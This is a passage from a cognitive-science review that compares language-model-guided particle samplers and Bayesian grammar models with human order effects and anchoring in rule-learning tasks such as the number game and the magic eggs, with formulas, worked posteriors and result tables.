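1. prompts the language model for new rules, taking account of the current particles, and puts the new rules in a pool with the old ones;
2. draws *n* rules at random from the pool, each with the same probability *q*;
3. gives each drawn rule *h*′ a weight;
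4. resamples in proportion to the weights.

The formula for the weight is

*w*′ = (1/*q*) × (1/*n*) × Σᵢ *w*ᵢ γ′(*h*′) r(*h*ᵢ | *h*′) / γ(*h*ᵢ)

Here *h*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ are the old particles and their weights, and γ is the prior times the likelihood of the examples before the newest one. γ′ also includes the newest example. The probability of stepping back from the new rule to an old one is r, which the researchers set to the same value for all rules.

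The formula is simpler than it looks. Within the pool, *q* and r are the same for every rule, and everything else except γ′(*h*′) concerns only the old particles. The weights are therefore proportional to

γ′(*h*′) = p(*h*′) × p(*e*₁ | *h*′) × p(*e*₂ | *h*′) × … × p(*e*ₜ₊₁ | *h*′)

This is the product from Bayes' rule, which does not depend on the order of the examples. The procedure checks every drawn rule against all the evidence so far, like a learner who remembers all six marbles but may not think of bag B. Order can affect the result only by changing which rules are drawn.

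A good rule may be unavailable because the language model never generated it or because it was lost by chance. If the pool contains ten rules and the procedure makes ten draws, any given rule has a 35 per cent chance of being left out. Resampling may then remove some of the rules that were drawn. A lost rule can return only if the language model generates it again.

### Proper weighting

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules* includes a proof that each step preserves a property called proper weighting. This property concerns questions that a rule can answer with a number, such as whether 35 belongs to the concept (1 for yes, 0 for no). If the particles are properly weighted, the average of each particle's answer times its weight, taken over many runs of the procedure, equals the exact posterior's answer times a constant that is the same for every question. Dividing by *q* corrects for biased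 proposals, so if the procedure draws one rule twice as often as another, each draw of it counts half as much.

Properly weighted particles can still produce order effects. The ten-particle learners who saw the red marbles first had such particles, yet their average credence in B was 44 per cent instead of 94. The learners who had lost B had very small weights, because bag A is unlikely to produce four blue marbles. Adding up the raw weights of all the learners would give B its correct 94 per cent. But each learner first rescales their own weights to total 100 per cent, so a learner who has lost B becomes certain of A.

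The proof also requires that the proposal step be able to produce any rule with nonzero posterior probability. In practice the step draws only from the pool, so it can produce only rules that survived from earlier or came from the language model. If a rule enters the pool in only one run in ten, it gets roughly a tenth of its proper weight on average. LLM-SMC-S therefore approximates Bayesian updating only over the rules that the language model suggests.

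### Which rules the language model gets to revise

In the 2024 version, the procedure ranks the current particles, which are candidate rules, by how well they explain the examples. It asks the language model to revise only the worst, which avoids revising rules that already work. The procedure gives the model one weak rule and the newest example and asks for nearby alternatives. In the instructions for a game about coloured blocks, a nearby alternative differs in one attribute or quantity. The procedure then checks the suggestions against all the examples and discards the poor ones.

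In one run, the rule "There must be a blue block" survived several rounds, partly because it was short. Then an arrangement with a blue block touching a green one failed the test, and the language model changed the rule to "there must be a blue block touching a red block". The new rule still required a blue block, much as an anchored learner's second guess keeps part of the first. With the batch method, which proposes rules from scratch using all the examples, the language model suggested that blocks must touch at least one other block, which an earlier test had ruled out.

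The researchers also steered the proposals through the wording of the prompts. For this game, the first prompt asked only for simple rules and forbade negative ones such as "there is no green block". They found that banning negative rules made the results more accurate and more like people's, so some of the resemblance to human learners comes from the prompt.

In the 2026 version, the prompt lists all the current particles, and the language model uses the whole set to suggest new rules. It can combine two rules or suggest an unrelated one, so it relies less on small edits. But the surviving rules may also influence its suggestions, so an order effect could come from the language model's response to the list as well as from the loss of particles. These two sources need different tests, because adding particles should reduce the loss of good rules but would also lengthen the list in the prompt.

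*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules* compares the 2024 method to a scientist who revises a theory bit by bit within an existing framework. It argues that deeper changes of view require reanalyzing a large body of past evidence. A learner on a garden path may need to do this.

### Five proposals against 500,000

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested their 2026 model on all 250 list functions. It used GPT-4 as its main language model and made only five proposals for each example, yet its accuracy across the functions followed people's far more closely than MPL's did with 500,000 search steps (the paper calls MPL "HL"). Five is well below the 30 to 60 rules that people might have time to consider.

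The contrast in search effort is smaller than these numbers suggest. Rule and colleagues gave MPL 500,000 steps to see what it could do with a long search, but with only 20 steps its learning rate was still within the human range on the 100 functions they modelled. They chose those 100 because the small programming language they gave the models could easily express them. They wrote the full set of 250 in a much richer language, so on the other 150 MPL probably lacked vocabulary as well as search time. A GPT-4 proposal also draws on a vast amount of earlier training, while MPL started with a short list of operations. The comparison shows that a learner with broad knowledge can find these rules after considering very few candidates, but it does not measure the total computation each model needs.

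The researchers also tried importance sampling, a batch method in which the same kind of language model proposes rules from scratch using all the examples so far. With the same limit of five, it matched people less well. Piriyakulkij and colleagues conclude that modelling the sequence of examples matters.

The difference may also arise because the online method carries good rules forward, so by the tenth example it can choose among rules from many rounds of proposals. A batch method that starts again has only five proposals. Giving the batch method 50 proposals at the tenth example would help separate the benefit of revising rules in sequence from the benefit of making more proposals.

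The list-function data cannot show an order effect because everyone who learned a given function saw its examples in the same order. For each function, Rule and colleagues tried 5,000 random orders and kept the one that scored best on criteria such as variety among the first five examples.

The researchers' model came closest to people's learning curves in 70 of the 100 cases mentioned earlier. MPL and importance sampling split the other 30 about equally, so a method that starts afresh each time was the closest match for about 15 functions.

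In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler procedure that learned the same 100 functions at about the same overall rate as people. A language model suggested 64 rules for each problem and condensed them to eight. It then wrote programs for each rule and revised the ones that failed, for up to three rounds. The procedure used no prior or weights, and kept the program that explained the most examples. It needed up to 257 calls to the language model for each problem, so it is not a plausible account of human effort. But because it learned at about the same rate as people without a prior or weights, a similar learning curve is weak evidence for Bayesian updating.

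Parab and colleagues also examined where the method failed. At least one of the 64 suggestions was correct in 46 per cent of trials, but a correct rule survived condensing in only 35 per cent. The programming stage made up for some of these failures, and the final program gave the right answer to a new example in 62 per cent of trials. This rose to 96 per cent when both earlier stages had found a correct rule. The quality of the initial suggestions was the main limit on performance, as one would expect from the arithmetic of blind search.

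### Which language model, and does it need Bayes?

Piriyakulkij and colleagues write that language models alone neither solve the list functions nor fit the human data. The published comparisons behind such claims mostly test Codex, GPT-4 and its close relatives, which OpenAI released between 2021 and 2024.

In Rule and colleagues' study, Codex wrote one program for each example and learned about as many functions as a person at the 25th percentile. The researchers could not tell whether their functions were in Codex's training data, so they also tested it on new examples of the same functions and got similar results. A later model would need the same check. Parab and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Codex did worse than people when they wrote programs directly from the examples.

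The 2024 paper also tests the methods on puzzles in which a machine makes a noise when certain objects are on it. The learner sees the machine respond to eight objects at once, runs seven experiments and then predicts the result for every combination of the eight. A language model working alone did not get every combination right in any of the 20 puzzles. The batch method did in two, or in three when it could also refine its rules, and LLM-SMC-S did in seven. With only 20 puzzles, the gap between seven and three could easily be due to chance, but the failure of the language model alone is clearer.

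In Ellis's study, GPT-4 estimated the probability that each item belonged to the concept. Its judgments in the number game were very different from people's, and it fitted the human data on shapes much less well than the full method did. But the comparison was uneven, because in the number game Ellis adjusted two parameters to bring GPT-4's answers closer to people's, while the full method had a prior with hundreds of adjustable parameters.

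Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, returned to the "wudsy" task with a range of newer models and described the shapes in words. They had the language models do the whole task without a separate Bayesian calculation, and also explored adjusting the models' weights. Across four experiments, the language models fitted people's answers at least as well as Bayesian models that build rules from a fixed logical vocabulary. The two kinds of model also made different predictions about the rules people would infer, so the language models were probably not just doing the same Bayesian calculation in another form.

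This weakens the claim that language models need Bayesian reasoning to learn as people do. Adding it may still help, but the comparison did not test this, since none of the rival models was a hybrid like Ellis's. A good fit to learning curves also does not establish that a language model shows anchoring.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose not to use reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They think human associative learning is closer to a language model's initial training, in which it learns to predict text, than to the heavily supervised training that comes later. GPT-4 also had some later training before its release, so the difference is one of degree. The researchers also argue that probabilistic reasoning needs many plausible rules, whereas reasoning models learn to produce a single best answer. A direct test would give both kinds of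 model the same examples, count the different rules each suggests and compare those rules with the ones people write down.

Studies with newer models are only indirectly relevant to this choice. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes four games in which reasoning did not always help models find a rule. Badly organised reasoning could add irrelevant or misleading steps that made the models less accurate, and better-controlled reasoning improved their accuracy. This gives some support to caution about reasoning models, although the paper identifies a problem with errors rather than with a lack of variety in the hypotheses.

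*Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) used GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 to suggest rules within the same family of samplers. The language models produced readable rules, and when they completed the task without finding the true rule, they failed in similar ways. Newer models can therefore replace GPT-4 in this role.

The study describes its GPT-5.2 version, when run with only one particle, as a form of win-stay, lose-sample. The original method avoids order effects in a group of learners only because each replacement hypothesis is drawn from the full posterior. A language model's suggestions aren't guaranteed to be drawn that way, so a group of these one-particle learners might show order effects.

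The number of proposals needed to match people also depends on the language model. When Ellis replaced Codex with Llama 2, an open model that is probably weaker, the match with people was worse with few proposals but nearly as good with many. Five proposals from GPT-4 may therefore resemble human performance because of that particular combination of model and number of proposals. A stronger language model might find the rules sooner than people do, and a researcher who had not fixed the number of proposals and the prompt in advance could restore the match by changing them.

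Even a close match would not show how people come up with their hypotheses. Ellis acknowledges that the method does not explain how people propose hypotheses or how they learn to do so. A language model may suggest humanlike rules because it has learned from a huge amount of human writing. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also do not explain how people develop their abilities without that much data.

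## Do people stay with an early guess about a number rule, and do the models match them?

Unlike the list functions, the number game can reveal an order effect, because its examples are single numbers and an experimenter can present the same numbers in any order.

### What people learn from a few numbers

In the game, a hidden computer program produces numbers from 1 to 100. The learner sees only numbers that belong to the concept, so one example fits many concepts. Ellis lists some that could have produced 16: square numbers, powers of two, even numbers, numbers ending in 6, and oddities such as "odds but also 16" or "97 and 16". After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people who are sure the concept is powers of two still think 24 is possible, but 23 extremely unlikely. Some of people's concepts are precise, like powers of two, and others are vague, such as "numbers around 20".

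Modellers usually give the learner two families of hypotheses. The version in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) has 33 arithmetical rules, such as primes, multiples of 3 and numbers ending in 7, and all 5,050 intervals of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100. To judge a model, researchers compare the probability it gives to each number with the share of people who said yes to that number. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) uses a correlation and the typical size of the error. The two measures can disagree, because a model that halves every human effect can still correlate perfectly with the human answers despite its errors.

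### Moving one number

Thaker, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2017), in *Online learning of symbolic concepts*, used the number game to look for garden paths. Their participants saw one number at a time and, after each, predicted which other numbers from 1 to 100 belonged to the concept. There were two orders:

- early: 30, **31**, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39
- late: 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, **31**, 39

Both orders contain the same seven numbers, all multiples of 3 except 31. The only difference is that 31 comes second in one order and sixth in the other.

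People who saw 31 early inferred something like "numbers around 30" and kept that guess after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. People who saw it late had already settled on multiples of 3 and ignored 31. Exact Bayesian updating predicts the same final belief for both groups, so the difference is an order effect.

Some participants also had to memorise three other numbers while they played. Piriyakulkij and colleagues, who modelled these data in 2026, report that this memory load made the anchoring stronger in the late order. They left the early group with the load out of their plots because its results were nearly indistinguishable from those of the early group without it. Because the load was itself made of numbers, some people may have mixed up the numbers they were memorising with the examples. A list of words would have avoided this.

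Thaker and colleagues conclude that people get stuck on hypotheses that look promising at first but turn out worse given later data, and that they get stuck more easily when they have less memory to spare.

### Which group has the better answer?

At first sight, the early group's response seems more reasonable. All seven numbers lie between 20 and 40, so "numbers around 30" fits them all, whereas the late group has to ignore a number that the program has just produced.

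But "around 30" doesn't explain why so many of the numbers are multiples of 3. Only a third of the numbers from 20 to 40 are. If the program picked from that range at random, the chance that at least six of seven picks would be multiples of 3 is 15 in 2,187, or under 1 per cent. The rule "multiples of 3 from 20 to 40" covers just seven numbers, and the sequence includes all of them except 27.

Most Bayesian models of the number game handle such coincidences with the size principle. If a program picks at random from the numbers that satisfy a rule, each pick has probability 1/|*h*|, where |*h*| is how many numbers the rule covers. Each example that fits both a narrow rule and a broad one therefore makes the narrow rule more probable relative to the broad one, as happened with "powers of two" and "even numbers".

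Joshua Tenenbaum's original model gave no credence at all to a rule that failed on a single example. *Automating the science of mind* relaxes this by supposing that one example in ten is a stray, meaning a number picked at random from the whole range. With a stray rate of ε, the likelihood of a number *x* is

p(*x* | *h*) = (1 − ε)/|*h*| + ε/100 if *x* satisfies the rule, and ε/100 if it does not.

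In this example, three rules have equal priors: numbers from 20 to 40 (21 numbers), multiples of 3 (33 numbers) and multiples of 3 from 20 to 40 (7 numbers). With ε at 0.1, a number that fits has a likelihood of 0.044 under the range rule, 0.028 under the multiples rule and 0.130 under the combined rule. A number that doesn't fit a rule has a likelihood of 0.001 under it. The exact posterior probabilities, in per cent, are as follows.

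| Early order | 20–40 | Multiples of 3 | Multiples of 3 from 20 to 40 | Late order | 20–40 | Multiples of 3 | Multiples of 3 from 20 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22 | 14 | 64 | 30 | 22 | 14 | 64 |
| **31** | 92 | 1 | 6 | 33 | 10 | 4 | 86 |
| 33 | 83 | 1 | 16 | 24 | 4 | 1 | 95 |
| 24 | 63 | 0.4 | 37 | 21 | 1 | 0.2 | 98 |
| 21 | 36 | 0.1 | 63 | 36 | 0.4 | under 0.1 | 99.5 |
| 36 | 16 | under 0.1 | 84 | **31** | 16 | under 0.1 | 84 |
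| 39 | 6 | under 0.1 | 94 | 39 | 6 | under 0.1 | 94 |

In the early order, the learner is right to switch to the range after seeing 31. Each further multiple of 3 is then about three times as probable under the combined rule as under the range, so the combined rule becomes the more probable rule again at the fifth number. A learner who still believes in "around 30" after the seventh number has kept that guess too long. In the late order, 31 should reduce the learner's confidence only a little.

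On these assumptions, the early group is anchored and the late group is nearly right to ignore 31, but only if the late group's rule stops somewhere near 40. The unbounded rule "multiples of 3" ends with a credence of about one in 10,000, so a participant's answer about 72 is more informative than their answer about 31.

### The verdict depends on the assumptions

A small change in the learner's assumptions reverses this result. The next table gives the posterior after all seven numbers, in per cent, under several sets of assumptions. The last two rows use Piriyakulkij and colleagues' likelihood, which is 0.99 for a number that satisfies the rule and 0.01 for any other, however many numbers the rule covers.

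| Assumptions | 20–40 | Multiples of 3 | Multiples of 3 from 20 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks, no strays | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Random picks, 1% strays | 40 | under 0.1 | 60 |
| Random picks, 10% strays | 6 | under 0.1 | 94 |
| Size ignored, 1% errors, equal priors | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| Size ignored, 1% errors, shorter rules favoured | 93 | 7 | 0.1 |

If the examples are picked at random, the range and the combined rule are equally probable when about one number in 150 is a stray. A participant who thinks that computer programs don't make mistakes should therefore believe in the range, whichever order the examples come in. A participant who thinks that the experimenter chose the examples by hand with no particular pattern in mind should also believe in the range, since the multiples of 3 are then no coincidence.

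People seem to use the size principle when someone who knows a concept supplies the examples. *Categories and Concepts*, a set of lecture slides by Lake, describes an experiment by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum in which adults learned invented words from pictures. When the experimenter called one Dalmatian a "fep", adults extended the word to most other dogs, but after seeing three Dalmatians called feps, they extended it almost only to Dalmatians. The three pictures fit both "dog" and "Dalmatian", but three Dalmatians in a row would be a coincidence if the word meant "dog".

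According to the same slides, this reasoning is legitimate when a teacher picks examples from within the concept, because the choice then gives information about the concept's size. When the learner picks the objects and the teacher only labels them, the choice gives no such information, because the learner made it without knowing the concept. In Thaker and colleagues' experiment the numbers come from the program, so participants have some reason to apply the size principle. An experimenter could test whether they do by telling one group that the program picks at random and another that a person chose the seven numbers in advance. If participants reason about how the numbers arise, the first group should move further toward multiples of 3.

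The verdict also depends on which rules the learner can consider. The 33 rules and 5,050 intervals in *Automating the science of mind* do not include "multiples of 3 from 20 to 40", because that combines a rule with an interval. Suppose the rules share half the prior probability equally and the intervals share the other half. The odds then favor the intervals that contain all seven numbers over "multiples of 3" by more than 100 to 1, even if the learner allows for one stray number in ten. A learner limited to these hypotheses should end up with something like "around 30" in both orders.

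A learner allowed more kinds of rules could also consider "multiples of 3, or 31", a patched rule like Ellis's "odds but also 16". Without a prior against such rules, the learner would always prefer them. The experiment can't separate people who patched their rule from people who dismissed 31, because both give the same predictions about every other number. A patched rule would still show the influence of the early guess, but a learner who accepts 31 as an exception has not ignored the evidence.

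Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe both groups as anchored. The order effect holds whichever answer is better. Anchoring is a stronger claim, because it means holding on to an idea beyond what the evidence supports. Both groups should end with the same posterior, so unless that posterior is close to an even split, only one group can be far from it. Both groups may have kept their first idea, but for one of them this was reasonable.

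The effect of the memory load weakly suggests that the range was the better answer and that the late group was on the garden path. The load changed the late group's answers but not the early group's, much as cutting the number of particles in the marble example hurt only the learners who saw the misleading reds first. The evidence is weak because nearly everyone in the early group may have already settled on "around 30", leaving the load nothing to strengthen.

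### Two models that hold a sample of rules

Thaker and colleagues explain their results with a model that builds number rules out of parts, as the models of the magic eggs do. It approximates the posterior with a sample of these rules, which it revises at random as each number arrives. Thaker and colleagues argue that if people learn by sampling, they should fail in the same ways as sampling algorithms. The version that Piriyakulkij and colleagues use for comparison has 130 particles (sampled rules), or 70 to model people under a memory load.

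Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran LLM-SMC-S, the sampler in which a language model suggests the rules, on the same two orders. It reproduced the order effect, leaning toward numbers around 30 when 31 came early and toward multiples of 3 when it came late. It also fitted people's answers better than the older model did, with 70 particles to the older model's 130. When the researchers cut the particles to 20 to represent the memory load, the model's anchoring became stronger, as people's had under the load.

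Comparing the model with an exact learner separates the sampler's effect from the posterior's. The model's prior divides a number rule's probability by about 2.7 for each word in it. "Multiples of 3" has three words, "numbers from 20 to 40" has five and "multiples of 3 from 20 to 40" has seven. Before seeing 31, an exact learner with this prior and an error rate of 1 per cent would give "multiples of 3" a probability of 87 per cent and the range 12 per cent. After seeing 31, it would give the range 93 per cent, whether 31 came second or sixth.

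In the early order, therefore, the model can match people without anchoring. An exact learner with the same prior and likelihood would move to the range at the second number and stay there, because without the size principle the later multiples of 3 fit the range just as well as they fit the rule "multiples of 3". Piriyakulkij and colleagues write that this later evidence suggests multiples of 3. That is true with the size principle, but their own likelihood doesn't favor that rule over the range.

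The late order is the strongest test of the sampler, because the exact learner would abandon "multiples of 3" when 31 appears, and people do not. The model can match people because it considers only the rules it already holds and those the language model suggests. By the sixth number, most of the surviving rules are probably about multiples of 3. The language model is given those rules when it makes new suggestions, so it may add an exception to one of them instead of proposing a range. "Multiples of 3 or 31" has five words and fits every example, as does "numbers from 20 to 40", so with the model's prior the two tie for the best score. If the model considers the first rule and not the second, it will go on predicting multiples of 3.

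The range can also disappear by chance. Suppose it has 2 per cent of the credence when the learner draws a new set of particles. The draw misses it 7 per cent of the time with 130 particles, 24 per cent with 70 and 67 per cent with 20, so a learner with fewer particles is more likely to get stuck in the late order. In the early order, the range has most of the credence from the second number on, and even 20 particles will almost never lose it. Reducing the number of particles could therefore alone explain why the memory load mattered in the late order but not in the early one. This pattern is better evidence for a limited sample than the direction of the order effect alone.

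### How much the match is worth

The particle counts are a weak point. Nothing about remembering three numbers implies that a person should have 20 particles left instead of 40, so the experiment supports the direction of the change more than its size. The same memory load also removes different shares of the particles in the two models, 50 of 70 (about 71 per cent) in the newer one and 60 of 130 (about 46 per cent) in the older one. If particles stood for a measurable capacity, researchers could estimate the count from one memory task and use it to predict how strongly people anchor in another, but the count of 20 describes only this experiment.

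Seventy particles may also be too many for a realistic model of a person. Piriyakulkij and colleagues argue that people could consider only a small set of hypotheses, and few people would say they had 70 number rules in mind. But resampling copies the probable rules, so 70 particles may represent far fewer distinct ones.

The better fit with fewer particles reflects where the hypotheses come from. A language model that has read the examples suggests rules that people would find natural, while a search that changes rules at random has to hold many more rules to include the same ones. Similarly, in Ellis's study, DreamCoder, an earlier program-learning system, considered 10,000 hypotheses for each set of numbers, about a hundred times as many as Ellis's method, and trained its neural network beforehand on 100,000 invented number concepts. But as with the list functions, these counts leave out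 what the language model learned before the task.

Language models do not always have humanlike intuitions about numbers, either. *CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of people and models on psychological experiments, looked for questions on which people clearly agreed with one another and the strongest models disagreed with them. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 ten times on each question, and one of its examples of severe disagreement comes from the number game. The researchers chose the examples because the disagreement was large, and describe them as illustrative, not representative. The examples are still one more reason to think that a sampler's match with people depends on the language model behind it.

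The fitted error rate, θ, cannot create an order effect because it is the same for both orders. It can change how strong the effect looks, because it sets how much a number that breaks a rule counts against that rule. Above about 12 per cent, "multiples of 3" becomes more probable than "numbers from 20 to 40" in the exact posterior. The late group would then be keeping the better of those two rules, and the early group would be the anchored one, as it is with the size principle and frequent strays.

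Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the fitted model on answers left out of the fitting, but those answers concern the same seven numbers, so good predictions show only that the model works for this sequence. It might do as well on others, but the choice of 31 matters. Because 31 lies among the multiples of 3 in the sequence, a simple range can include them all. If the sequence had 71 instead of 31, no narrow range would fit, and under most of the assumptions in the tables above, the learner should treat 71 as an error or an exception. Such a sequence would give a clearer standard for judging who is anchored.

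Participants in this experiment all saw the same examples and could not choose them. This makes the order effect easy to interpret, but it prevents participants from testing their guesses. If they could ask whether 32 belongs to the concept, they would learn at once whether to prefer the range or the multiples of 3.

In *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, Chari and Pattanaik (2026) built a learner of this kind for the number game. They used a language model to propose rules as programs and Bayes' rule to reweight them. Choosing the most informative test helped the learner with compound rules and rules with exceptions, but slowed it down on simple ones. Tests near the edge of a rule pushed it toward hypotheses for which the language model wrote invalid or overly specific programs. A sampler that matches people when it is given examples may therefore make new errors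 when it has to choose its own.

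## Can the order of lessons put a concept out of reach?

In the number game, both rules that people settle on ("around 30" and "multiples of 3") are easy to think of. The magic eggs of Zhao and colleagues are a harder test, because the learner has to assemble the true rule from parts. That rule multiplies the stick's segments by the egg's stripes and then subtracts the egg's spots, so an egg with two stripes and one spot turns three segments into five.

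Participants watched three eggs touch three sticks, wrote down a guess at the rule and predicted the results for eight new pairs. They then watched three more, revised their guess and made the same eight predictions again. All the examples stayed on the screen. Zhao and colleagues compared four orders:

| Order | First three examples | Last three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | stripes vary, no spots | stripes and spots both present |
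| Deconstruct | stripes and spots both present | stripes vary, no spots |
| Combine | stripes vary, no spots | one stripe, spots vary |
| Flip | one stripe, spots vary | stripes vary, no spots |

The construct and deconstruct groups saw the same six examples, so exact Bayesian updating gives them the same final beliefs.

### After the same six examples

The next table gives the results at the end of the session. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the true rule, and guessing would score about 6 per cent.

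| Order | People | Accuracy | Stated the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | 107 | 44.7% | 37.8% |
| Deconstruct | 117 | 22.6% | 6% |
| Combine (experiments 1 and 2) | 106 | 41.7% | 24.5% |
| Combine (experiments 3 and 4) | 114 | 44.0% | 25.4% |
| Flip | 126 | 35.2% | 8.7% |

The construct group was about twice as accurate as the deconstruct group and about six times as likely to state the rule. Zhao and colleagues tested the gap in accuracy as if every prediction were independent, which overstates the precision because one person's eight predictions tend to be right or wrong together. But even with one observation per person, the gap is about five standard errors.

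The result also held when the researchers swapped the roles of stripes and spots. Zhao, Bramley and Lucas (2022) had reported the first experiment alone in *Powering up causal generalization*. There, 39.3 per cent of the construct group stated the rule and nobody in the deconstruct group did. The gap in accuracy was smaller, at 46.9 against 33.0 per cent.

The written guesses suggest what went wrong. After the first three examples, the researchers classed the guesses of 89 per cent of the deconstruct group as complex, compared with 31.7 per cent of the construct group. One person wrote that the stick shrinks if there are more stripes than dots, stays the same if the numbers are equal and grows if there are more dots. Others gave a separate rule for each example. Half of the people who began with a complex guess kept it or made it more elaborate after seeing the three simple examples.

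Those simple examples also taught people less when they came last. They led 40.2 per cent of the construct group to say that one feature multiplies the stick, compared with 24.8 per cent of the deconstruct group. Adding the 6 per cent who found the whole rule to the second figure narrows the difference.

This meets the definition of a garden-path effect, since the same evidence came in two orders and one of them kept most people from finding a simple rule that explains all of it. It is less clear how much of the gap arose because the deconstruct order hurt people and how much because the construct order helped them by giving them an easy first step. The deconstruct order may have done no more harm than showing all six examples at once. No group saw the six examples together without first committing to a guess. Such a group would show whether the elaborate early guesses blocked the better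 rule or whether people lacked an easy first step toward it.

### Storing a part and using it again

Zhao and colleagues explain the effect with an adaptor grammar. An ordinary grammar builds every rule from the same basic parts, each with a fixed probability. An adaptor grammar also stores whole rules once they have proved useful and then uses them as if they were basic parts, a process the researchers call cache and reuse.

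Their simulated learner works in rounds:

1. It chooses how deeply to search, with a preference for shallow searches.
2. It draws up templates for rules of that depth and fills their gaps from its stock of parts.
3. It keeps only rules that fit all the examples exactly.
4. It stores up to three of these, along with their components. If no rule fits, it stores nothing.
5. It starts the next round with the enlarged stock.

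Suppose that in the three stripes-only examples, one stripe leaves a stick of three segments at three, two stripes turn two segments into four, and three stripes turn one segment into three. A learner who considers only rules with one operation has 147 to choose from. Only "stripes times segments" and the same rule with its terms reversed fit the examples. The learner stores "stripes times segments" as an eighth part alongside stripes, spots, segments and the four numbers.

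Now the spotted eggs arrive:

| Stripes | Spots | Segments before | Segments after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

With eight parts, the learner can write 192 one-operation rules. One of them, "the stored part minus spots", fits all six examples. The stored part already contains one operation, so the learner has found a two-operation rule by searching only one operation deep.

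If the spotted eggs come first, none of the 147 rules fits, and the learner stores nothing. When the simple examples follow, the learner needs a rule that explains all six examples, and the 147 rules fail again. The true rule is among the 6,174 rules with two operations, where it also appears twice because its terms can be reversed. A learner who tries these in random order without repeats needs about 2,060 attempts on average to find it. Searching the same way, a learner given the helpful order needs about 49 attempts to find the first part and 97 to find the rest.

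Storing also changes how probable a rule is. Suppose the stock holds *C* entries, of which *N* are different, and a particular rule appears *M* times. The chance of building something new, and the chance of reusing that rule, are

new: (α + *Nd*) / (α + *C*)  reuse: (*M* − *d*) / (α + *C*)

The settings α and *d* control how readily the learner reuses what it has. With α at 1 and *d* at 0.2, a learner with ten stored entries, five of them distinct, has an 18 per cent chance of building something new. A rule that appears four times has a 35 per cent chance of being reused, and one that appears once has a 7 per cent chance. A stored rule's length does not affect these chances, so "stripes times segments", a compound the learner once had to find, is now as easy to pick up as a basic part.

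### Why this differs from losing particles

The marble learner loses bag B because the first two marbles are misleading.

In the egg task, the learner given the bad order never thinks of the true rule, and the first lesson leaves nothing to build it from. The early evidence is not misleading, since all three spotted eggs fit the rule and carry more information about it than the simple ones. Forgetting is not the problem either, because every example is still on the screen. Holding a hundred particles instead of ten would not help if none of them could contain the rule.

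The effect requires both a growing stock of parts and a limited search, as the worked example shows:

| Learner | Construct order | Deconstruct order |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed parts, shallow search | misses the rule | misses the rule |
| Fixed parts, deep search | finds it | finds it |
| Growing parts, shallow search | finds it | misses the rule |
| Growing parts, deep search | finds it | finds it |

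Such a learner should therefore escape the garden path if given more time to search or a hint that supplies the missing part.

### Two orders that test the theory further

The construct order might help only because it starts with easy examples. The combine and flip orders test more specifically whether people use their first rule as a unit inside their second.

In both orders, the spotted eggs have exactly one stripe. Multiplying by one changes nothing, so the examples fit two rules equally well. One multiplies first (stripes × segments − spots) and the other subtracts first (stripes × (segments − spots)). If an egg has three stripes and one spot, and the stick has four segments, the first rule gives 11 and the second gives 9. The two rules are equally long, so a Bayesian learner with fixed parts considers them equally likely.

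If people store their first rule whole, the combine order should lead them to multiply first, because they learn about stripes and then subtract the spots from the result. In the first two experiments they did, with 26 people stating the multiply-first rule and one stating the other. The group also became more certain of its guesses after the second set of examples, even though these examples did not settle how the two parts fit together.

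The flip order should have the opposite effect, because people who learn "segments minus spots" first should multiply that whole quantity by the stripes. Fewer people did state the multiply-first rule in the flip order, 8.7 per cent against 25.4 per cent in the combine order. Accuracy was also lower, at 35.2 against 44.0 per cent, but this gap is less certain because it is under two standard errors if each person counts as one observation.

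But few people turned to the subtract-first rule, though the theory says they should have. Their predictions matched it 28.8 per cent of the time and the multiply-first rule 35.2 per cent of the time. (The rules agree on any egg with no spots, so some answers count for both.) Zhao and colleagues report that five people stated the subtract-first rule and 16.7 per cent stated the multiply-first rule, but that percentage seems to be 40 of the 240 people in both groups. Only about 11 of the 40 were in the flip group, so the fairer comparison is 11 against five, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

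The flip order therefore weakened people's preference for multiplying first without reversing it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people also have a general preference for joining ideas by adding or subtracting. Someone who has learned "stripes multiply" and "spots subtract" can join the two without deciding which goes inside the other, then multiply first by the usual convention. Some people wrote guesses that left the order open in this way, for instance that lines multiply the segments and dots subtract them. On this account, the order of the lessons would compete with habits from school arithmetic.

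### Which models match people's answers

The next table shows how much better each model predicted people's answers than random guessing did, on the logarithmic scale described earlier. The plain adaptor grammar processes the lessons in the order they arrived. The reprocessing version differs only in that it mixes its predictions with those of a learner who took the lessons in reverse order.

| Model | Construct | Deconstruct | Combine | Flip | Total |
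|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptor grammar with reprocessing | 1,233 | 1,092 | 2,486 | 1,828 | 6,639 |
| Adaptor grammar | 1,191 | 979 | 2,067 | 1,595 | 5,832 |
| Fixed grammar | 895 | 228 | 1,790 | 1,546 | 4,459 |
| Gaussian process regression | 80 | 464 | 587 | 1,034 | 2,165 |
| Similarity | 234 | 345 | 609 | 750 | 1,938 |
| Multinomial regression | 89 | 60 | 109 | 457 | 715 |
| Linear regression | 92 | 198 | 321 | −122 | 489 |

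The bottom four models do not form rules. Gaussian process regression fits a smooth function to the examples, the similarity model copies the results of similar examples, and the other two regressions weigh the numbers of stripes, spots and segments.

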